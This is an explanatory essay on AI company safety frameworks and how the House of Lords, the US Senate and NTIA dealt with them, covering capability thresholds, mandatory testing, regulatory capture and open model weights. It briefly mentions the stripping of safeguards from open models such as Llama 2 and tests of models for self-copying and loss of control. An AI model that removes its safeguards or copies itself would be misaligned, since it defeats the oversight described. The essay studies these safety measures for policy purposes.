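In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues examined the RSP alone in more depth. The government's section on responsible capability scaling contained 27 detailed recommendations, and the four researchers each picked six they considered essential. They kept the eight that at least half of them had chosen, and merged two on thresholds. They found the RSP's thresholds too high and its external checks too weak. They also found some thresholds too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk.

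They also objected that Anthropic had tied the ASL-4 threshold for misuse to the level of risk from other sources instead of setting a fixed limit. If advances in biotechnology raised the annual risk of a biological catastrophe without AI to 10%, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the stricter safeguards applied.

### The dispute over scaling policies and regulation

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, defended scaling policies in an October 2023 essay on how they relate to regulation. He was not neutral, since Anthropic had written in its first RSP that it followed a framework he and the centre's evaluations team were developing. But neither he nor the team thought voluntary policies were enough. The team, which later became the independent non-profit METR, said so in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's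 policy.

Christiano gave three reasons why voluntary policies could not replace regulation: some companies would not adopt them, nobody would adequately oversee those that did, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He still expected the policies to make good regulation more likely. A published policy gives officials an existing practice to cite when they justify a rule, and gives outsiders something specific to criticise. It also makes it easier to accept that a company may sometimes have to stop. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the policies would make regulation harder. He admitted he was no expert on this political question and relied partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience believed.

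He thought that very good policies, properly implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. A lasting global pause that also covered AI hardware production would cut it further, but he considered this politically difficult and very costly, and did not want it to be the only option. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone might not help much, because chips would continue to improve and development could move to countries with laxer rules.

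Critics objected first to the name "responsible scaling policies". *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* pointed out that it assumes responsible scaling is possible and that a company should normally continue to scale. Soares wanted to reverse this default. He thought the situation would look much less dire if companies promised not to build stronger models unless they really needed to, and specified in advance what would show such a need. In his view, even the most conscientious companies were continuing by default and giving vague conditions for stopping, though he welcomed those conditions as a first step towards an indefinite halt.

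In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, argued that the policies lacked basic parts of risk management and gave a misleadingly rosy picture of the danger. He compared them with ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, and wanted companies to build on established methods. If a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction from an ASL-3 model, Campos wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling". He suggested calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating clearly at the start of each one what it was and was not.

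Other critics feared that when companies took these policies to governments, legislators who started from Anthropic's framework would discuss which tests should trigger which safeguards, and might never ask whether the company should be building such models. The framework also covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, which left out much of the harm that other campaigners wanted to regulate. These critics thought a company that lobbied for its own framework as a basis for law was helping to capture its regulator, and that because the framework seemed safe, it would weaken demand for anything stricter.

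Christiano agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call a private company "responsible" if it created a 1% risk of extinction, and that the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) might be wrong if it gave a false sense of security. But he thought a company with a public policy was still in a better position than one without. He argued that criticism of particular weaknesses could push companies to improve and support the case for laws stricter than their policies. An Anthropic employee reposted Amodei's summit remarks on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website where much of the argument took place, hoping to clarify the company's view. Some readers welcomed the statement that RSPs were not a substitute for regulation but wanted Amodei to add that the world might need a long pause if companies could not show that their models were safe.

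Much of the disagreement was about what would happen without scaling policies. Christiano thought the likely alternative was less action, and if so, even a weak policy would help. His critics hoped for a halt or much stricter rules, and a weak policy would do harm if it made those less likely. Neither side could show in 2023 which alternative was realistic. Christiano's case seems stronger for that year, when no government was close to imposing a halt, but it depended on governments going further than the companies.

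By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), although twenty had signed the Seoul commitments to do so. METR also compared the policies with new rules in California and guidance under the EU's AI Act, so officials had taken up at least some of the same ideas.

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

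## Evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

Between July 2023 and February 2024, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, investigated large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Google DeepMind answered its questions in person, and OpenAI answered in writing after missing its session. Anthropic gave no evidence. The committee concluded that the government could not rely on the companies' promises for long and recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

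### What the committee asked

The Communications and Digital Committee asked what Britain had to do over the next one to three years to respond to large language models. *Large language models*, the inquiry's official page on the UK Parliament website, lists the deadline for written evidence as 5 September 2023, two weeks before Anthropic published the RSP.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee included its call for evidence in its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee asked how the models would develop, which risks were greatest, and whether the government's plans dealt with them adequately. Under those plans, from March 2023, existing regulators would apply five general principles with no legal force to AI in their own fields, and there would be no new AI regulator.

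The committee later asked OpenAI more pointed questions: how credible a catastrophic risk was, whether there were "credible warning indicators" for the next generation of models, and whether more regulation was needed or would stifle innovation. A warning indicator is a sign that officials could measure before any harm occurred, like the signs health authorities watch for in a pandemic. The capability thresholds in a safety framework are meant to provide such signs for one company's models, so the question gave any developer with a framework an obvious opportunity to describe it.

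### OpenAI's missed session and its letter

OpenAI was due to appear on 21 November 2023, four days after its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, announced that nobody from the company was available (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She expected OpenAI to honour its commitment and give evidence before the inquiry ended. She had planned to ask whether it would stop operating in the EU because of the AI Act, a threat Altman made in May and withdrew within days.

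OpenAI replied on 5 December, after Altman had returned to lead the company. Its five-page *written evidence (LLM0113)* did not really answer the question about catastrophic risk, and members could not ask follow-up questions. OpenAI wrote that it took the full spectrum of risks seriously and listed what it was doing about them, but it gave no probability or timescale.

OpenAI mostly listed practices that Altman had already described to the Senate in May. It also cited the White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had announced a $10 million fund for independent safety research.

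The main new item in OpenAI's evidence of 5 December was a team called Preparedness, which "will develop a Preparedness Framework" covering evaluations, monitoring and governance. OpenAI published the first version 13 days later. The Lords therefore received only a plan, without the risk grades or the rules on when OpenAI would stop. Those would have answered the question about warning indicators much better. OpenAI had a fair reason not to send an unfinished document, but it then had six weeks before the committee finished its report, and the committee lists no further evidence from the company.

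On warning indicators, OpenAI wrote that measurement of the risks from frontier systems was "still nascent" and that it was "exploring and building" dangerous-capability evaluations. It had used the same phrase in its filing to the US Commerce Department in June. OpenAI may well have made progress in those six months, but it did not describe any in the letter.

OpenAI wanted regulation that would encourage safety while preserving access to the technology's benefits, with as much coordination between countries as possible. It supported policy efforts in two areas:

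- Better measurement of the most advanced systems' risks. Improved tests would help policymakers decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations".
- Red teaming by independent experts. Outsiders should validate OpenAI's approach to safety, and their risk assessments should inform its decisions at least in part, so that it could develop safeguards before deployment.

OpenAI did not mention licensing, which it had supported in Washington in May and June. Its reference to heavier obligations leaves room for licences, and the company may have fitted its answer to a government that did not want a new AI regulator. Still, its request was much weaker than its position in Washington. OpenAI did not say whether the law should require independent red teaming, who would choose the testers, or what would happen if they found a serious fault. A developer could have met the request as written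 by hiring its own testers and taking some account of their advice.

### Google DeepMind's oral evidence

Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a professor at Cambridge, appeared on 21 November. The other witness was Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie said that medicine had agreed risk registers and indicators while AI seemed to have none, and asked what to look for. Andrulis said researchers had some ideas, but models had already done things that some of the best researchers had thought impossible. Ghahramani listed present risks such as bias, disinformation and phishing, and warned that a model with access to someone's bank account could go badly wrong. He also cited Google DeepMind's 2021 classification of language-model risks.

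A classification helps a company decide what to test for, but it does not show when a model has become dangerous, and Ghahramani named no measurement that would. He also did not mention the possible system of risk categories for future models that Google DeepMind had described in its submission for the Bletchley summit, published less than four weeks earlier.

Ghahramani put more weight on outside testing. He said Google DeepMind used both internal and external red teaming, and that it was "incredibly valuable" to have a third party such as the AI Safety Institute assess models' risks. The government had launched the institute at Bletchley less than three weeks before, and he hoped it would be running quickly.

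Baroness Fraser then asked whether anyone could have enough confidence in self-testing or red teaming before release. Ghahramani answered that the work had to continue after release, as it did for Google Search, where people ask how to make a bomb or whether they can safely take a drug. This is sensible advice about product safety, but he did not say how much confidence the tests gave him. Nobody asked whether Google DeepMind would hold back a model if the institute objected to it.

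When Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked about regulation at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ghahramani replied that AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important a technology not to regulate well". He favoured a sector-based approach for many uses, much as Google had in June, with lighter rules for lower-risk fields such as entertainment. He thought existing law already covered many misuses of AI, though AI might let bad actors commit them on a larger scale. He also wanted investment in safety research, because regulators could not control risks that nobody understood.

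He called transparency important but "not a panacea". He argued that someone who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters would still not know what it does to users, since that also depends on the safeguards and products built around it. His point holds for parameters, but Lord Hall had raised transparency together with audits, and an auditor would mainly want to know which tests a company ran and what it found. Outsiders can learn a great deal from published test results without seeing the parameters.

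### Google's written evidence and Anthropic's absence

Google and Google DeepMind also submitted joint written evidence. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's account of it, Google generally supported openly available AI but thought powerful open models posed security risks serious enough to need more guardrails. It warned that once a model is openly available, people can get round any safeguards and the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible". Google DeepMind also wanted Britain to follow its own regulatory path rather than copy another country's. The committee counted Google among the technology companies calling for further action on testing.

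Google's warning about open models has a sound technical basis, but it also suits Google, which keeps its most capable models closed. The committee noted that witnesses' interests partly shaped the debate about open and closed models.

Anthropic is not on the committee's list of witnesses for oral or written evidence, and the list does not show whether the committee invited it. Its absence left a gap in the evidence, because until 18 December Anthropic was the only one of the three companies with a published framework. It could have told the Lords which test results would make it stop training, and they could have asked whether those were the right ones. The committee mentions neither the RSP nor the Preparedness Framework when it discusses warning signs and mandatory testing.

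### Catastrophic risk and the missing warning signs

The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage, following the British government's National Risk Register. This threshold is lower than the one Anthropic set in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The committee considered three ways a model could cause such a catastrophe. It might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, make cyberattacks much more destructive, or fail suddenly after an operator had connected it to critical infrastructure such as the electricity network.

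The committee judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years but thought nobody could rule it out. It thought a threat to humanity as a whole would almost certainly not arise within three years, and very probably not within ten. In its summary, it called concerns about such a threat exaggerated.

The committee relied quite heavily on developers for its three-year judgement. It cited an oral session with independent and industry experts and five written submissions, three of them from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's letter is an odd source because it contains no timescale. Developers have reason to play down the danger to reassure customers, but also to exaggerate it, since that can support rules that burden their competitors. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence either way, though the committee also had submissions from the government and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

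The committee's finding on warning signs is better supported. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that there were no agreed indicators for AI catastrophes and said that describing and measuring the dangers was part of the AI Safety Institute's work. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and which signs would precede it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds would not have refuted McLean, because each company had set its own, but they could have served as a first draft of agreed indicators.

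Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Amodei in July, doubted that better tests would be enough. He told the committee that operators in high-stakes industries such as nuclear power have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that AI developers could not do this. He thought companies should have been designing safe systems from the start rather than adding safeguards to systems they did not understand, as they were doing. The committee accepted part of his argument and asked the institute for ways to encourage safer design.

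### The case for mandatory tests

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models for research and safety purposes. Outside testing in Britain depended on such promises. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee welcomed them but thought it "naïve" to believe they would be enough in the long term.

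The committee's first reason was that OpenAI's crisis had shown how suddenly the leaders a government makes a deal with can be replaced by people who might not share their views. The committee also saw 25 years of litigation and controversy over technology companies as a sign that the friendly period would end. And some powerful models would come from countries where Britain had little goodwill. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, acknowledged that the government had no testing agreements with Chinese firms.

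Even if a company cooperated, the government had no clear power to act on a bad result. The committee asked what would happen if a developer released a highly risky model. Camrose suggested that the developer might break an existing rule and be penalised. The committee was not persuaded, because no safety benchmark had legal standing and it was unclear who would be liable for the harm.

It therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. The government would receive the results and could require a developer to follow its safety recommendations. If there was a credible threat to public safety, officials could suspend a model's release, order a recall or tell websites to take the model down. These powers would let the government act before harm occurred, and they went well beyond what either OpenAI or Google DeepMind had proposed to the inquiry. The recommendation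 was closer to Amodei's request to the Senate in July, although he had wanted failed tests to stop a release as a rule.

The committee left the details of the tests to the AI Safety Institute, working with industry, regulators and civil society. It did not define a high-risk model or set a pass mark. It listed size, computing power, cost and capability as possible ways to decide which models the tests would cover, and thought capability was probably the most important and the hardest to use. It wanted a mix of measures that could change with the technology and would not unduly hinder new companies, particularly those offering open models.

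A takedown notice, one of the proposed powers, would have limited effect on open models because it does nothing about copies people already have. Controlling these models would depend mainly on the power to suspend a release, so tests would have to find the danger beforehand.

The recommendation is also in tension with the committee's conclusion that extensive primary legislation aimed solely at language models was not yet appropriate, because the government would probably need a new legal power to stop a company from releasing its product. A short law covering only a few models would be consistent with both positions and is probably what the committee had in mind, but the committee did not set out what such a law would contain.

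### The warning about regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry's interests. The committee thought lobbying could cause this, but that it could also happen without bad intent. Officials who lack technical knowledge turn to the few companies that have it, come to share those companies' view of the problem, and write standards that the companies already meet. New competitors find those standards harder to meet.

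Several witnesses feared this was already happening. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about AI risk. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger". Critics also complained that developers' talk of catastrophe distracted from present problems such as bias and copyright infringement.

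The committee concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It based this on trends such as the shortage of expertise in government and the spread of industry lobbying groups, and did not identify any British rule that a company had already captured. It also examined the financial interests of Ian Hogarth, the investor the government had chosen to lead its AI taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute. He had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee stressed that nothing suggested a link between his investments and government policy, but wanted more public information about how officials managed such conflicts.

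As remedies, it suggested that departments could measure how a new standard would affect competition, appoint people to argue against their own policies, train officials in the technology, and consult publicly on technical benchmarks. These would be useful precautions for any government that wanted to turn a company's safety framework into law. In a public consultation on Anthropic's thresholds, for example, rivals could object that the tests favoured Anthropic, and independent scientists could object that they were too lenient.

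The committee wanted the government to use companies' expertise but keep the decisions for itself, and did not see the danger of regulatory capture as a reason to avoid testing. That position is reasonable but difficult to maintain while most of the people who know how to test these models work for the companies that build them.

### The government's reply

The government replied on 17 April 2024. Donelan (2024) agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough forever and that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every jurisdiction" once people understood the risks better. She also agreed that it was too early for a law aimed solely at language models, and repeated that the government would not "rush to regulate".

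Donelan did not accept the committee's main recommendation. The response mentions possible future duties of transparency and accountability for developers of the most capable models, but does not commit to mandatory tests or to powers to suspend or recall a model. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year. Labour won the general election that July, so the promise passed to a new government.

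Donelan argued for waiting because the government knew too little about the risks and about which safeguards worked, and so might choose the wrong measures. This is a good argument against setting a pass mark in law, but a less convincing one against requiring companies to share their test results, which would have helped the government to learn. Donelan herself warned that officials would have to remain "highly vigilant" about compliance because companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems.

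On warning indicators, she pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which had hired 30 technical experts and was building its own tests for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control and harm to society. The government was also compiling a register of AI risks. The committee had wanted the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, to examine liability across the whole supply chain, but the government was consulting legal experts instead. The government's early findings supported the committee's concern, because businesses that used AI could be liable for faults from a model's development that they could neither understand nor fix.

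Donelan's answer on regulatory capture was thin. She explained that researchers joining the institute had to declare conflicts of interest, but did not take up the proposals to measure effects on competition or to challenge policies systematically. Her covering letter cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that the government's approach was a success. Support from the companies a policy is meant to govern is weak evidence that it works, and citing it was unfortunate in reply to a report that had warned about those companies' influence.

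Baroness Stowell responded in a letter of 2 May, and Donelan replied on 16 May, according to the UK Parliament's inquiry page. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's dealings with Parliament in 2025 are a test of the voluntary system that Ghahramani had recommended. Google signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

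Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. Three weeks later it published a simplified six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". The company said in May that a fuller technical report would follow when it made the final version of the model family available to everyone. A longer report seems to have appeared in late June, about three months after people began using the model.

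In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, published the letter. The signatories objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside evaluations, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the government's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

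Google DeepMind told Fortune magazine, which reported the dispute, that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

If that is correct, the voluntary testing that Ghahramani had welcomed did take place, and the letter does not show that Google released an untested model. The complaint was mainly about disclosure. But in the statement as Nolan reports it, Google does not say when the institute ran its tests, what it found or whether Google changed anything as a result. The public could not tell whether the institute had examined the model before people started using it.

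Google and the parliamentarians also seem to have disagreed about when a model counts as released. Google called the March version a preview and tied the full report to the final version. The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because a malicious user can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. The original promises seem to have left these details to the company.

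The mandatory tests that the Lords committee proposed in 2024 would have solved only part of this problem. The government would have had a right to see the results and could have suspended the release if they were alarming enough. But the committee didn't ask for companies to publish the results, so the public might have waited just as long for the model card.

Like Google, Meta and OpenAI reported less than critics expected. Nolan notes that Meta published a similarly brief card for Llama 4, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had some grounds for this, since its reasoning models performed better on many benchmarks, but no outside body had the power to decide whether the exemption was justified.

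## The Senate's AI forum of December 2023 and the 2024 consultation on open model weights

In December 2023 the US Senate held a closed forum on AI risk, and in early 2024 the Commerce Department consulted the public on models whose weights anyone can download. These were among the first American proceedings in which a frontier developer could cite a published safety framework. Only Anthropic had one at the time of the forum, but OpenAI also had one by 27 March 2024, when it and Google filed comments on open weights.

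### How the forum worked

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023. He thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Senators met more than 150 invited experts behind closed doors over nine forums. Fortune (2023) reported a backlash before the first session against the guest list and the secrecy.

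The Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, on 6 December 2023, was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), the majority leader set aside the first hour for risks and the second for solutions, and said he hoped to hear "specific policy solutions". Participants had to submit written statements of up to five pages beforehand (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Those statements are the best public evidence of what the companies told the senators, though executives may have said more in person.

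### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the senators

Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the forum. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Kaplan said he did not think existing models posed an imminent danger. He wanted to prepare for later ones because training a model still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could scale up much further.

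Kaplan devoted about a page of his statement to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and most of the rest to Anthropic's research. He wrote that the policy's system of AI Safety Levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrow its safety procedures, although the policy makes this commitment explicitly. He did not give the senators any of the thresholds or explain which test results would trigger a pause.

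He also did not ask Congress for a law. He called such policies a "valuable prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation" and offered to share what Anthropic learned from its own. He was encouraged that British officials had called on other developers to propose similar policies. His statement was closer to Amodei's remarks at Bletchley a month earlier than to Amodei's request to the Senate in July for mandatory tests.

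OpenAI's representative was Aleksander Mądry, who led its Preparedness team. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, wrote that the company was "currently developing" its framework. He did describe the parts:

- OpenAI would test its models for catastrophic risks and forecast how those risks would grow.
- It would keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of risk it was not yet tracking.
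- It would set thresholds that would trigger changes to its security, development and deployment.
- The Preparedness team would report regularly on the evidence, and an internal advisory body would inform decisions.

Mądry told the senators more than OpenAI had told the House of Lords in its letter the day before. But he did not say where any threshold would be set or what OpenAI would do when a model crossed it, so the senators could not judge how strict the framework would be.

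Mądry did not ask Congress for anything. He used only two of the five pages he was allowed, so he could have repeated Altman's May proposal for licences but did not. Perhaps he left policy to colleagues because he ran a technical team, but Schumer had called the meeting to discuss policy.

### The case for proof of safety and the case against licences

Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in July, wanted the government to be able to stop the development or release of advanced models. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that a developer of a potentially catastrophic system should have to demonstrate its safety before fully training it, and again before release. He compared this with the approval of new drugs, where the company has to supply the evidence. He also wanted a regulator to hold an off-switch for systems that proved unsafe.

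Bengio's proposal reversed the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy. The RSP let Anthropic keep treating a model as ASL-2 until a test showed signs of greater danger, whereas Bengio's rule would require a developer to stop if a test was inconclusive. He thought this would give companies a strong reason to fund safety research. It might also amount to a ban for some time, since, according to the same statement, nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions. Bengio probably found that acceptable, because he thought that uncontrollable AI "must never be built".

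Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed rules of this kind. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he complained that people who predicted catastrophe offered "minimal or no data". He expected large companies to exploit a licensing system to shut out start-ups, and warned that heavy regulation could let China take the lead from America. Most of his statement defended open-source AI. He argued that when anyone can inspect software, thousands of people look for flaws and fix them, whereas flaws in closed systems can stay hidden.

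The argument about inspection works better for ordinary software than for AI models. A programmer can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that even specialists can barely interpret. Casado asserted that recent advances "have now solved this problem", but Kaplan, in his statement for the same session, called understanding models' inner workings "a very difficult problem". Open weights help outside researchers study a model, but publishing them does not make its dangers visible. Casado's point about licences is sounder, and it did not depend on either company's statement that day, since neither had asked for licences.

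Schumer closed the session by saying he thought everyone could agree that the government must "create and enforce guardrails" (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). Bengio and Casado would have meant very different things by "guardrails". Senator Mike Rounds, a co-host, told reporters that the organisers had "five or six" bills in view but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

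### Why open weights needed a separate consultation

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had run the 2023 consultation on accountability, opened this one in February 2024 and received 332 comments. NTIA published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

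Google had already warned the House of Lords that users can get round an open model's safeguards and that nobody can reverse its release. NTIA also pointed out that the developer cannot watch for misuse when users run the model on their own computers. But running it locally could also let a hospital use the model without sending patients' data to another company.

At the Senate forum, Bengio wanted a regulator, "not the CEO of a company", to decide whether a powerful model could be open. He noted that researchers had removed the protections from Meta's open Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, went further and wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. This seems unlikely to stop a determined user. Russell himself thought it "trivially easy" to remove an open model's guardrails,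 and the shutdown code would probably be no harder to remove.

### How OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to weights

OpenAI (2024) began its comment with its own release decisions. In 2019 it published progressively larger versions of GPT-2, watched for misuse, and released the full weights when it saw little. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own service, where it could cut off customers. OpenAI argued that this control had recently helped it and Microsoft disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

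OpenAI proposed to decide whether to release the weights of future models as it would decide on any other release, by assessing whether safeguards kept the risk at "medium" or below on the scale in its Preparedness Framework. It thought such an assessment made sense whether a developer meant to publish the weights or sell access. For open models, however, it said that testers should try the changes a malicious user could make, such as fine-tuning the model on harmful material, and that the developer might not be able to count on safeguards that such a user could remove.

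If a model rated "high" on biological weapons without safeguards and "medium" with them, OpenAI could sell access to it. If OpenAI published the weights, however, an attacker could remove the safeguards and restore the model to "high", so the same rule would normally forbid publication. OpenAI did not work through a case like this, but the conclusion follows from the framework and the two adjustments.

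OpenAI suggested that a developer might still release the weights of a model that posed severe risks if it could reduce those risks by making the outside world more resilient. For instance, it could give operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could improve their defences, while governments improved the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These are good ideas in any case, especially as OpenAI expected today's most advanced capabilities to spread eventually whatever any one company did. But as a condition for releasing weights, resilience is much harder to check than a test score, and OpenAI did not say who would decide that society was ready.

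OpenAI also limited which developers should do these assessments. It said they should be expected only for models that cost "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create, because the tests could consume much of a small developer's budget. Based on the evidence available in early 2024, it also considered cheaper models much less likely to be dangerous. This is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it uses cost rather than capability to decide which models need testing. As algorithms improve, a developer could reach a dangerous capability for less money and fall outside the rule.

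Throughout, OpenAI wrote about what developers "should" do but did not ask for a law requiring it. It did not mention licences or registration, which it had proposed to the same agency nine months earlier. It "strongly" supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, and asked officials to help improve the science of evaluation.

### Google's higher bar for open models

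Google had a commercial interest in both closed and open models, since it sold access to Gemini and had just released the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) predates the Frontier Safety Framework, so it relied on the company's 2018 AI Principles and its tests of Gemma. It also mentioned a security framework for Google's most advanced models that the company was still "in the process of" developing. The description of this framework closely matches the system of risk categories that Google DeepMind was "exploring" before the Bletchley summit.

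Google's account of the Gemma tests was more useful than the principles. Its staff fine-tuned the model to behave as badly as possible and measured how close it came to dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and copying itself. They found nothing of concern. Google wrote that it held open models to a higher standard than its closed ones because it would have fewer ways to correct a mistake in an open model.

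Google gave a good reason for caution about any test made on the day of release. Users keep finding ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts or access to tools. Google cited research by Davidson and colleagues, which found that most of the improvements surveyed raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. If a model becomes dangerous in this way, a closed developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, but a developer that has released the weights can do little, even if its tests were accurate at release.

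Google wanted thresholds beyond which developers should not share weights, set with help from governments and civil society. It thought the US government had a crucial part in defining acceptable limits where weapons of mass destruction were concerned. It suggested that guidelines might also ask developers to offer their most capable models through a controlled service "for an extended period" before releasing the weights. But it urged the Commerce Department not to restrict releases before experts had agreed on better definitions, and in particular not to rely on computing power alone. Google wanted responsibility for misuse of an open model to fall mainly on whoever was closest to the final use.

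It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a comment. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* includes no comment from Anthropic in its selection, but it also omits OpenAI's. Anthropic addressed open models in October 2024, when it argued for targeted regulation.

### Whether capability thresholds favour closed developers

OpenAI and Google agreed that a developer's duties should depend mainly on what a model can do. Publishing a model's weights adds little to the danger of weapons if the model cannot help anyone make one, and a model that can help is risky even when the developer only sells access to it. On this view, a law that regulated models because they were open would burden harmless ones and miss dangerous closed ones. Google still wanted a stricter test for open release, whereas OpenAI proposed the same process for open and closed models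 and accepted that it might be harder for open models to pass.

Supporters of open models distrusted this reasoning, partly because of who was offering it. Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of broad claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition", as the Open Source Initiative summarised its filing. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, thought restrictions would have serious drawbacks and achieve little. Databricks, a data company, wanted to allow open weights even for the most advanced models and to put the duties on the businesses that deploy them.

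Their suspicion has a basis in how the thresholds work. OpenAI's rule favors closed developers, though it sounds neutral, because it lets a developer pass by adding safeguards and only a closed developer can be confident that its safeguards will stay in place. If two companies had equally capable models, the one that sells access could pass while the one that releases its weights failed. Google's suggested trial period has a similar effect, because a company with its own cloud service can easily host a model for a year, while a non-profit might struggle to pay for it.

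The rule could still be right, because the two developers' safeguards do differ technically, and lawmakers who ignored that difference would underestimate the danger of open release. Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in the outcome, as an investor in start-ups that might want to build on open models. The objection is more persuasive about where a threshold should lie. A closed developer that sets the threshold too low can block open competitors while keeping its own products on sale, and few outsiders have the expertise to show that the threshold is wrong.

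As a partial remedy, researchers at Stanford and Princeton suggested judging open models by their "marginal risk", meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. OpenAI and Google used the same idea. Under this test, a developer can't treat every harmful answer as a reason for secrecy, because an answer already in a library adds little risk. But somebody still has to measure the added risk and decide how much is too much.

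### NTIA's decision to monitor

On 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict them immediately. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It adopted the marginal-risk approach and also saw benefits in open weights, including more competition and more research outside the large companies.

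NTIA set out a cycle in which the government would first collect evidence by supporting research and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures from developers of both open and closed models. It would then compare that evidence with benchmarks and thresholds it maintained. If the risks grew, it could restrict access to particular models or take other precautions. This kept the companies' idea of acting when a model reaches a defined level of danger, but the government would set that level, which partly answered the open-model advocates.

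NTIA wrote that even with a perfect forecast of what models would be able to do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Restricting a model after its weights have been openly released would be too late, but NTIA also admitted that, without better monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model.

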